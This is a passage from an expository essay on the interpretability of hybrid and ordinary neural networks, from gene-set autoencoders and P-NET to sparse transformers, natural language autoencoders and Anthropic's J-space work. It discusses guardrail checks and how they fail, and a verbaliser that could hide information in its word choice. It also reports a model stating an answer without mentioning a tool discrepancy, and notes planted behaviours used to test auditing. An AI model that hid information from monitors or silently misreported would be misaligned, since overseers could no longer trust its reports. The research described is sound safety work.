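Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. Biologists usually summarise the results by gene set, a list of genes that work together on a task such as responding to a virus. Databases such as Reactome contain hundreds of these lists.

Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity*, built the lists into a variational autoencoder. VEGA's encoder is an ordinary deep network that receives all the gene measurements. Its latent layer has one variable for each gene set, 674 of them with the Reactome lists. The decoder is a single linear layer, which predicts the activity of gene i as

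x̂ᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ

Here zⱼ is the activity of gene set j, wᵢⱼ is a learned, non-negative weight, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if gene i is on list j and 0 otherwise. As an invented example, suppose a gene is on two lists, with a weight of 0.8 for "interferon signalling" and 0.3 for "antigen presentation". If those sets have activities of 2 and 1, the decoder predicts (0.8 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) = 1.9 for the gene.

The readable half of VEGA is therefore the decoder, which maps the named variables back to the data, whereas in the bird classifier it is the part that maps the concepts to an answer. VEGA's names are better supported, because the "interferon signalling" variable can raise the predicted activity only of genes on the interferon list. An autoencoder with an unrestricted decoder has no comparable constraint tying a variable to its name.

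Seninge and colleagues deliberately left the encoder unrestricted. They also tried applying the gene lists to the encoder, with and without the restricted decoder, but the version with an unrestricted encoder best separated known cell types and states.

The resulting values look sensible. The interferon variable separated blood cells treated with interferon from untreated ones. In developing brain tissue, the cell-division variable tracked the activity of MKI67 (R² = 0.64), a standard marker of dividing cells that is not on that variable's list. This is decent evidence that the variable follows cell division, although MKI67 may have been among the encoder's inputs.

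The variables' names are less reliable where gene sets overlap. If two sets share most of their genes, either variable can account for the same data, and Seninge and colleagues warn that training may pick one arbitrarily. They use dropout to encourage the network to keep both. Because many genes belong to no set, they also add a few unlabelled variables that connect to every gene. These can capture information meant for the named variables, so Seninge and colleagues recommend using 16 or fewer.

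Gene sets are also incomplete, and VEGA's decoder cannot correct them. *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases* (Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2023) introduces expiMap, whose decoder can link a gene to a set that omits it, though a penalty keeps such links rare. Another penalty switches off redundant sets. When researchers add data from new patients, expiMap can also create variables that have no predefined gene set, which a person must then interpret from the genes they affect. The encoder is again an unrestricted non-linear network, which Lotfollahi and colleagues chose for flexibility.

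### A network with a name on every node

P-NET goes further and names every hidden unit. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, trained it on 1,013 prostate tumours to distinguish primary cancers from advanced, treatment-resistant ones. Each unit in the first hidden layer represents one gene and receives data on that gene's mutations, extra copies and deletions. Later layers represent 3,007 biological pathways, from narrow to broad processes. Two units connect only if a pathway database lists one as part of the other.

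P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93 and outperformed several standard methods. Elmarakeby and colleagues say it offers "complete model interpretability". To find which units mattered, they used DeepLIFT, a post-hoc method that divides the output among the units that contributed to it. The gene MDM4 ranked unexpectedly high. When they disabled it in prostate cancer cells in the laboratory, the cells multiplied more slowly.

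Identifying MDM4 is a real success, but it reveals little about the hidden pathways. Extra copies of the gene were also much more common in the resistant tumours (p < 0.00001), so a simple count could have identified it too.

Naming a unit also does not fix its meaning. P-NET's training data record whether each tumour was resistant, but not how active the cell-cycle pathway was in each patient. The "cell cycle" unit receives information only from cell-cycle genes, but training can combine that information in any way that helps to predict resistance. This is the same identifiability problem, and it arises here even though all the hidden layers are named.

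### Retraining the same network

If a pathway's importance score reflects a fact about cancer, it should not depend on the random numbers used to start training. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET 50 times on the same data. Accuracy hardly changed, and many importance scores stayed similar, but a considerable number changed. In two of the six layers, the unit that ranked first in the published model typically ranked second in the retrained ones. DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less consistent. The correlation between the importance scores of two retrained copies ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some pairs of copies ranked the units in nearly opposite orders.

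Stable importance scores can also be misleading. Esser-Skala and Fortelny gave P-NET artificial data in which every gene predicted the outcome perfectly, so no gene was more informative than any other. Some units still consistently scored much higher than others, purely because of their position in the network. The researchers also shuffled the outcomes among the real patients, which left nothing to learn. The network's predictions fell to chance, but its importance scores were about as large as before and had a correlation of 0.48 with the original ones. With both the real and the shuffled outcomes, a unit's score was more closely related to the number of units feeding into it, directly or indirectly, than to its number of direct connections, which P-NET already adjusts for.

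Esser-Skala and Fortelny correct P-NET's gene scores by subtracting the scores obtained with shuffled data. MDM4 still stood out after this correction. TP53, one of the best-known cancer genes, received a negative score, so its high rank owed more to its position in the network than to the patients' data. When they trained P-NET on four types of cancer, the raw scores were suspiciously similar across types, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.83. After the correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. They interpret this drop as a sign that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. That is plausible, but subtracting one noisy score from another would also lower the correlations.

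In a 2023 review of 25 similar models, only one had been trained more than once and only one had a control with shuffled labels. Two years later, Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025) reviewed 86 papers in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* and found that the field still lacked standard benchmarks.

Autoencoders like VEGA have the same difficulty. In *AUTOENCODIX*, Joas, Jurenaite and colleagues (2025) trained such a model five times, with different random starting points and data splits. Only some latent variables came out nearly the same each time. When the variables stood for chromosomes instead of pathways, the larger chromosomes gave more stable results. The X chromosome's variable separated men from women, but the Y chromosome's did not, although only men normally have one. Joas and colleagues explain that the Y chromosome has too few genes to affect the reconstruction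 much, so its variable was poorly trained.

They also found that tuning the training settings for better reconstruction sometimes made the variables less stable. The most stable variables came from lower learning rates than ordinary tuning would select. A researcher who tunes for accuracy alone may therefore get a less trustworthy interpretation without noticing.

### Shuffling the wiring

In another test, *Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) left the data unchanged but replaced the biological connections in each of 15 published pathway networks with an equal number of random ones. A unit labelled "cell cycle" would then receive input from an arbitrary set of genes. The researchers ran each version 20 times.

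None of the 15 networks was significantly better with the real pathways, and three were significantly better with random ones. P-NET showed no clear difference. *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* (2023) reports a similar result for the genetics of inflammatory bowel disease, where connections from the KEGG pathway database did no better than the same number of random connections. One reason may be that only a third of the genes in that dataset belonged to any KEGG pathway.

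Caranzano and colleagues argue that these networks benefit from having few connections, which limits overfitting, rather than from having connections that match real pathways. The randomised networks also ranked many of the same genes as important. In a model of cancer recurrence, the 100 most important features included 21 known tumour genes with the real pathways and 20 with random ones.

Finding no difference in 20 runs does not prove that there is none. The comparison also covers predictions and input genes more thoroughly than hidden pathways. But it does remove one common argument for trusting the labels. If a network predicts equally well with false labels, accurate predictions are not evidence that a network's labels are true. The nonsense-word experiments on image classifiers led to the same conclusion.

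More recent work gives the labels some support. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) added 100 false connections to the known ones in a cell-signalling network. If the data contain enough information about the real connections, training should shrink the weights of the false ones. They trained 50 models for each combination of three datasets and three strengths of a penalty on large weights. In seven of the nine combinations, the false connections ended up weaker than the known ones.

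The two exceptions came from one dataset, at the low and medium penalties, and the medium penalty gave that dataset's best predictions. As with Joas and colleagues' autoencoders, the settings that predicted best did not produce the most believable internal structure. Nordenstorm and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting such a network.

Their result is compatible with Caranzano and colleagues' because weakening a few false connections among many good ones is easier than detecting that the whole map is wrong. Their network also predicts the activity of many proteins that control genes, while P-NET predicts a single yes-or-no outcome, and the richer target is probably harder to predict well with wrong connections.

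These experiments complicate the opacity argument. Every layer of P-NET is labeled, yet people still struggle to say what its units do. So even if every unit in an encoder had a label, reading the labels would not be enough to understand what the units do.

### A small code in physics

Physicists have tried to get neural networks to find meaningful variables without telling them which variables to look for. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built SciNet, whose encoder compresses a set of observations into a few numbers. The decoder receives those numbers and a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a given time, and computes the answer. The encoder and decoder are both ordinary networks, but people can hope to interpret the numbers passed between them because there are so few.

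For a damped pendulum, SciNet stored the frequency and the damping in separate units and left the spare units at zero. Iten and colleagues then gave it measurements of a quantum system and varied the length of the code. The error dropped when the code reached two numbers for a single qubit and six for a pair, as quantum theory requires. They found these lengths without interpreting any unit.

In Iten and colleagues' best-known example, SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. They allowed the code to change from week to week only by adding a constant. That rules out angles measured from Earth, because Mars sometimes appears to reverse direction. They assumed circular orbits, so angles measured from the Sun do change by a constant amount each week, about 6.9° for Earth and 3.7° for Mars. SciNet's code consisted of mixtures of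 these two angles.

Iten and colleagues discovered this by plotting the code against the angles that astronomers already use and seeing that they matched, not by reading the encoder. They call their four examples toy examples and acknowledge that it would be hard to extract insight from a code that matched nothing in a textbook. Comparing the code with known angles gives what Wetzel and colleagues call a functional interpretation, which explains what a network computes overall, rather than a mechanistic one, which explains how its operations produce the result.

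### Replacing the network with a formula

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, present what may be a counterexample to the opacity argument, because their method rewrites the whole network. They simulated four or eight particles that attract or repel each other and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. The network has two learned parts:

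aᵢ = φᵛ(particle i, Σⱼ φᵉ(particle i, particle j))

The function φᵉ takes a pair of particles and computes a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach particle i, and φᵛ turns the total into an acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same form, with forces as the messages and division by mass as the last step.

A message can have 100 components, far more than a force needs. Cranmer and colleagues therefore either limited its length to the number of spatial dimensions or added a penalty that pushes unnecessary components towards zero. They then checked how well the true forces accounted for the main components, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit:

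| Simulated system | No constraint | Short messages | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, two dimensions | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gravity-like force, two dimensions | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gravity-like force, three dimensions | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Electric charges, two dimensions | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |
| Electric charges, three dimensions | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 |

Without a constraint, the messages bore almost no relation to forces. Short messages were essentially the forces, apart from a possible rotation. If the messages have no spare components and their total has to determine the net force, they can hardly be anything but the individual forces in different coordinates. The penalty usually worked as well as shortening the messages, but it failed completely for electric charges.

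The next step is symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Cranmer and colleagues ran it on each learned function separately, replaced the functions with the formulas, and refitted the constants to the data. The final model contains no neural network. They recovered known force laws this way and found a new formula for how dark matter concentrates near other cosmic structures. The new formula worked better than the original network on data unlike the network's training data.

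Splitting the network into parts makes the search feasible. In one illustration, finding two functions together might mean trying each of a billion candidates for one with each of a billion for the other, or 10¹⁸ combinations. Once a network has learned the functions separately, two searches of a billion candidates each are enough.

The opacity argument fails for systems like these if a physicist uses the formula instead of the network, because the results no longer depend on an uninterpreted encoder. If the physicist keeps using the network and the formula only describes it, the encoder's opacity still matters, because the formula and the network may differ on some inputs.

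The method has worked on small problems, in simulations of at most eight particles where each function depended on a few quantities such as mass, charge and position. The computation needed for symbolic regression grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the bird classifier's encoder takes about 268,000 pixel values. Splitting that encoder into parts would not help much by itself, because each of its filters is already a formula, a weighted sum of a modest number of inputs, and nobody has names for most of those inputs. Cranmer and colleagues could read their formulas because the variables were masses and distances, and because they knew in advance that the problem divided into pairs.

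### Checking the encoder without reading it

Most scientific models will not reduce to a formula. For these, defenders of hybrid networks have a different reply, probably their strongest. They argue that the generative side, which states how causes produce data, already determines what the encoder should output. If that side is readable, people can check the output without knowing how the encoder computed it.

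Suppose that there are two possible causes, A and B, and that they are equally likely before anyone sees the data. The readable model states that A would produce the observed data with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.02. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | data) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1 / 0.11 ≈ 91%

If an encoder outputs 50%, anyone with the readable model can show that it is wrong. The check would be the same whether the encoder had a billion parameters or produced that number at random.

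Variational autoencoders use this relationship in training. Their objective equals

log P(data) − KL(encoder's answer ‖ correct answer)

where KL is zero only if the two answers agree. In the example, log P(data) is log 0.11, or −2.21. The encoder that reports 50% pays a penalty of 0.55 and scores −2.76. Training lowers such penalties on average, but a user can also apply the check to one particular case.

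VEGA has a normal distribution for the latent variables and a linear decoder, so if the noise is also normal and its size is known, a biologist could calculate the latent variables without VEGA's encoder. With one gene set and one gene, for example, the model might be x = 2z + noise, where z and the noise each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the measured value is x = 5, the correct distribution for z is normal, with mean 2 × 5/(2² + 1) = 2 and standard deviation 0.45. An encoder that gives a mean of 0.5 is off by more than three standard deviations. With 674 gene sets, the same calculation means solving 674 linear equations, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

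This reply is stronger than the comparison with measuring instruments because users can check each new case instead of relying on a validation study of past cases. It therefore directly contradicts premise 4, that faults in the encoder can reach the output unnoticed. It does not help the bird classifier, whose readable head runs from attributes to species, because no part of that network specifies how likely a photograph would be if the bird had black wings.

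### Where the check fails

The check tests whether the encoder agrees with the model, so it can't detect errors in the model itself. Suppose B actually produces the data with probability 0.2, and the model's figure of 0.02 came from an outdated database. The right answer is then 50%, but an encoder that reports 91% passes. Caranzano and colleagues' results make this a practical worry. Most of their networks were predictors rather than generative models, but if real and random pathways often fit the data equally well, a readable decoder could also be wrong for a long time before anyone noticed.

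A related problem is that the list of causes may be incomplete. If a third cause, C, is as likely beforehand as the others and produces the data with probability 0.5, the probability of A falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.02 + 0.5), or 28%. The encoder's 91% was correct for the original list but is far too high once C is included. Data that look improbable under every listed cause can warn that one is missing, but this example gives no such warning because A explains the data reasonably well.

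The last difficulty is the amount of computation, because the denominator of Bayes' rule sums over every possible explanation. With 50 gene sets that are each on or off, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. VEGA avoids this sum only because its decoder is linear, and Seninge and colleagues say that this linearity limits how well it can generate data.

A version of the check that takes less computation compares only two explanations. The ratio of their probabilities does not depend on the other explanations, so A should be ten times as probable as B whatever the others are. Two calculations are enough to show that an encoder giving them equal probability is wrong. But someone has to propose the explanations to compare. If two very different explanations fit equally well and the encoder reports only one, comparing that one with slight variations of it will not reveal the omission. The training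 penalty for the omission would be only log 2, or about 0.69.

None of this is reassuring unless people can also understand the generative model. An ordinary image autoencoder's decoder defines correct answers too, but about variables that may have no human meaning.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system designed for safety that would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. It would divide the work between a world model, which would generate theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine, which would answer questions by estimating the probabilities those theories imply. Both parts would express their uncertainty, and the system would consider many theories together instead of committing to one.

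The inference machine corresponds to the encoder. It could be a large neural network that nobody understands, because the theories and the data determine what it should answer. Training it with more computing power should bring its answers closer to those.

One suggested use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes serious harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. In the example above, suppose the limit is 5% and the action is harmful if B is the true cause. The correct probability of B is 9%, so the guardrail should block the action, but an inference machine that outputs 1% would allow it. Comparing the machine's probabilities for A and B would expose the mistake, because their ratio is 99 when it should be 10.

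The check's limits are more serious here. A force law fits on one line, but a theory that predicts the effects of a new drug or a financial policy might need many thousands of statements. People could read every statement and still be unable to follow what they imply together. Lipton described this failure of simulatability for large linear models. Exact answers would also be hardest to compute for complicated plans, where a guardrail matters most.

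If a neural network also proposes the theories, people can read the ones it produces but cannot see why it missed others. Considering many theories reduces the danger of relying on a single wrong one, but it does not help if they all omit the same cause of harm. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and does not test a trained system of this kind, so it does not show how often this would happen.

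## Attempts to interpret the rest of the network

According to the opacity argument, the encoder is a set of ordinary layers that nobody has interpreted. Some researchers are trying to make sense of such layers, by constraining every layer during training or by analysing ordinary networks after training. If they succeed, the encoder of a hybrid network need not remain opaque.

### Layers that act linearly on each input

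B-cos networks, which Gao and colleagues cover in their survey, change the basic operation of every layer. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A B-cos unit computes

‖x‖ × |cos θ|ᴮ × sign(cos θ)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input x and θ is the angle between x and the weights, which have length 1. With B = 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum. A larger B shrinks the output when the input and the weights point in different directions, so training favours weights that match useful patterns in the data.

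Suppose the input is (3, 4) and the weights are (1, 0). The input has length 5, and the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights is 0.6, so an ordinary unit outputs 5 × 0.6 = 3 and a B-cos unit with B = 2 outputs 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. A weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0) would give the same result as the B-cos unit. For any single input, each layer therefore acts as a matrix, and multiplying these matrices gives one matrix W(x) for the whole network. The output is exactly W(x)x, so each pixel's contribution to it can be calculated.

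An encoder built this way could show how much of its value for "black wings" came from the wings and how much from the scenery. The concept layer alone can't show this, and saliency maps show it unreliably.

However, an input's contribution can differ from the effect of changing that input. In the example, the second input contributes 0 × 4 = 0, but changing it from 4 to 0 raises cos θ to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. The second input was therefore lowering the output, even though its listed contribution was zero. The breakdown fails Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition, which requires attributions to predict the effect of an intervention. It also doesn't show what the hidden units represent or why the network gave those pixels those weights.

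Researchers have adapted pretrained language models to use B-cos operations and then trained them further. The survey warns that designs like this can limit what a network can learn and make it less efficient to train. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which replace each weight with a learned curve that a person can plot, are slow and unstable to train, and they do worse than ordinary networks as the model or the input grows.

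### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are easier to trace because they have far fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. (Yutong Gao, not Leo, led the survey.) After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

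They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of units and connections that could do the task without the rest of the model. They fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average value and required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

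The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two values. The first detects any quotation mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The model then writes the matching mark.

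A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (right) |
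| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |

The circuit therefore implies that the model will fail on long nested lists, and Gao and colleagues found that it did. They also made it fail by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. The long-list failure also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers understood this part of the network the way engineers understand a mercury thermometer, well enough to predict where it will fail. No result for the bird classifier's encoder provides nearly as much understanding.

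Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Steerling-8B's concept layer needs far less, but leaves the transformer uninterpreted. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the best models, and they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Each of their three detailed explanations took about a day's work, on a task they chose because its circuit looked simple. The units in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the diagram omits have another 1,217. Someone who didn't already know the task would probably struggle to find the circuit.

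Later work has examined individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model. It also counts the zero weights as interpretable, since they need no explanation, and concludes that a large fraction of all the weights are interpretable. The first result is more useful, because if 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, 99.9% would count as interpretable even if nobody understood any of the nonzero ones.

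Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model to match the computations of an ordinary model that was already trained, along with "bridges" that translate between the two models' hidden states at each layer. When they changed the value in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. They suggest training bridged models on one important type of behaviour, since covering everything a large model does would take too much compute.

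### Tracing an answer through an ordinary model

Attribution graphs are used to try to find circuits in models trained without interpretability constraints. Researchers first train a second network to imitate the model's layers using many features, few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In one case, features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, before the model wrote the second line, which ended with that word.

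The imitation is imperfect, so the graph includes error terms for what the features fail to reproduce at each layer. Together, the features and error terms give exactly the original answer. As with Steerling-8B's residual, this exact match is not evidence that the features mean anything. The graph can trace influence that arrives through features back towards the prompt, but influence that starts at an error term is unexplained.

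Gao and colleagues point out that the graphs also don't fully explain why an attention head attends to one word and not another. The general connections between features are noisy, so researchers have to build a new graph for each prompt to get a clean result. An earlier method based on sparse autoencoders produced circuits with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues worry that such circuits partly reflect the features researchers chose, and not only the model's mechanism.

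### Reading the neurons directly

Researchers turned to learned features because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In one well-known image network, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Researchers can therefore trace circuits using the network's own neurons, without a second network to approximate them.

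*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. In a language model, each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the hidden state. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The combination seems arbitrary if one looks only at what activates the neuron.

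Shone and Dunlap, whose work was part of an Anthropic fellowship, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, so the researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. The 1% figure is encouraging, but it does not show that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron could still add unrelated concepts in different contexts, and a reader would then need to know the context to interpret it.

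*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more figures on how much of a model such descriptions capture. The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its mixture-of-experts layers each time the model ran, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

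AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time. That test is fairly easy because it used random text for comparison, so a description of the general topic might be enough to pass. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement of this kind could.

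Tigges and colleagues tested each description against what the neuron did, so their descriptions are much better supported than P-NET's labels, which its designers assigned before training. But the 73% figure applies to the strong activations of one neuron at a time. If descriptions replaced every neuron at once, small errors in early layers could grow in later ones.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire work but points out that the field began partly to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary text may not cover those situations. This is the same difficulty with validation as in the measuring-instrument objection.

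InceptionV1, an image network, is an older relative of the bird classifier's encoder. Cammarata, also at Goodfire, reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer, but that 99% to 100% were easy to interpret after changes to the architecture, with the same training data and model size. Cammarata blames the earlier difficulty mainly on design flaws and weak tools, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. If it is right, some encoders may be much easier to interpret than critics assume. Interpreting each neuron would still not be the same as understanding how thousands of them work together to detect a wing.

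### Turning hidden states into sentences

Natural language autoencoders describe a hidden state in ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two networks that both start as copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives a hidden state h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor produces an estimate of h, written ĥ, from the description alone. Training rewards both networks for reducing the difference between h and ĥ.

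The researchers, who work at Anthropic, report the fraction of variance explained:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average hidden state. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of what they would get by always guessing the average.

This design is itself a hybrid network, with readable text between two uninterpreted networks, so it is also prone to leakage. The verbaliser could encode information in its choice of words or the order of its points, and the reconstructor could learn to decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the training objective does not enforce this. In some early experiments that skipped preliminary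 training on summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, one description for a passage about Korean history mentioned a historical source that doesn't appear in the passage. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and so were statements that recurred at several positions in the text. Researchers can check statements about the passage against the passage itself, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning this way, so they don't know how often those are false.

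Despite this, the method has led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user spoke Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

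In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this explanation, because a feature for "ends in 91" influenced the answer more than one for "ends in 92".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the method shows what a hidden state contains at one point, but not the algorithm that produced it. Each description therefore has the same limit as a concept layer. Researchers can request descriptions at many positions, but describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation, at a single layer, would take about 5 million tokens of text.

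### A readable part that nobody designed

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models develop something like an interpretable layer without anyone designing one. They found a small set of internal representations that a model can put into words and reason with. Most of the model's other processing happens without them. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain in which a few contents become available to many processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities between the workspace in this theory and the one in language models.

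The researchers began by measuring how a small change to the hidden state h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final hidden state at that position and later ones:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the weights that turn the final hidden state into word scores gives one direction in the hidden state for each word. A hidden state that points strongly in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some point, though not necessarily next. Gurnee and colleagues describe each hidden state using the few directions that fit it best, usually no more than 25, and call this part of the state the J-space, which never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

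One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, though not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in two larger models.

The researchers then tested whether the J-space has a special role or is one of many places where the information is stored. For each unspoken idea, such as the spider, they found a representation by a method that didn't use the J-space, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically held 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when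 they kept the idea's J-space values fixed, so the outside part had most of its effect by changing the J-space.

Other tasks hardly used the J-space at all. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Original response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
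| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" was present in the J-space during all four tasks, so a reader could easily mistake it for the reason the model continued in Spanish. Other information appeared there only when a question called for it. For example, the model could break lines at the right width with no sign of a character count in the J-space, but when asked for the count, it used one that appeared there.

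Suppressing the strongest J-space contents across many layers had equally uneven effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and judging the sentiment of a text, but its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell to near zero.

These results support the defenders' view that a small readable part of a hybrid network can matter much more than its size suggests. Variance, like the number of parameters, is a poor guide to importance. The J-space also shows more than one stage of a computation, because it carries meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readings in that order. By contrast, the bird classifier's concept layer and Steerling-8B's concept module provide a reading only near the end of the network.

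Critics can point out that the model uses the rest of its hidden state, a very large side channel that bypasses the J-space, for fluent and often complicated work. Recognising black wings in a photograph seems more like this automatic processing than like answering a two-step question, although the experiments tested language models, not image encoders. The J-space readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and they can miss concepts that need several tokens because each direction stands for a single token.

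A hidden bias could bypass the J-space too. Gurnee and colleagues say that a sufficiently practised behaviour might run without it. In the earlier loan example, a model that had learned to associate certain names with refusal might automatically reject applicants with those names, without any of the readable words referring to ethnicity.

The result also raises a concern about natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions fail to reconstruct 20% to 40% of the variance. If less than a tenth of the variance can decide an answer, the part they miss could contain something important.

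### Finding a planted behaviour

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that common interpretability methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can give convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Researchers therefore need to test interpretability methods on cases where the answer is known. They can create such a case by training a model to behave in an unusual way and asking an investigator to discover what they did.

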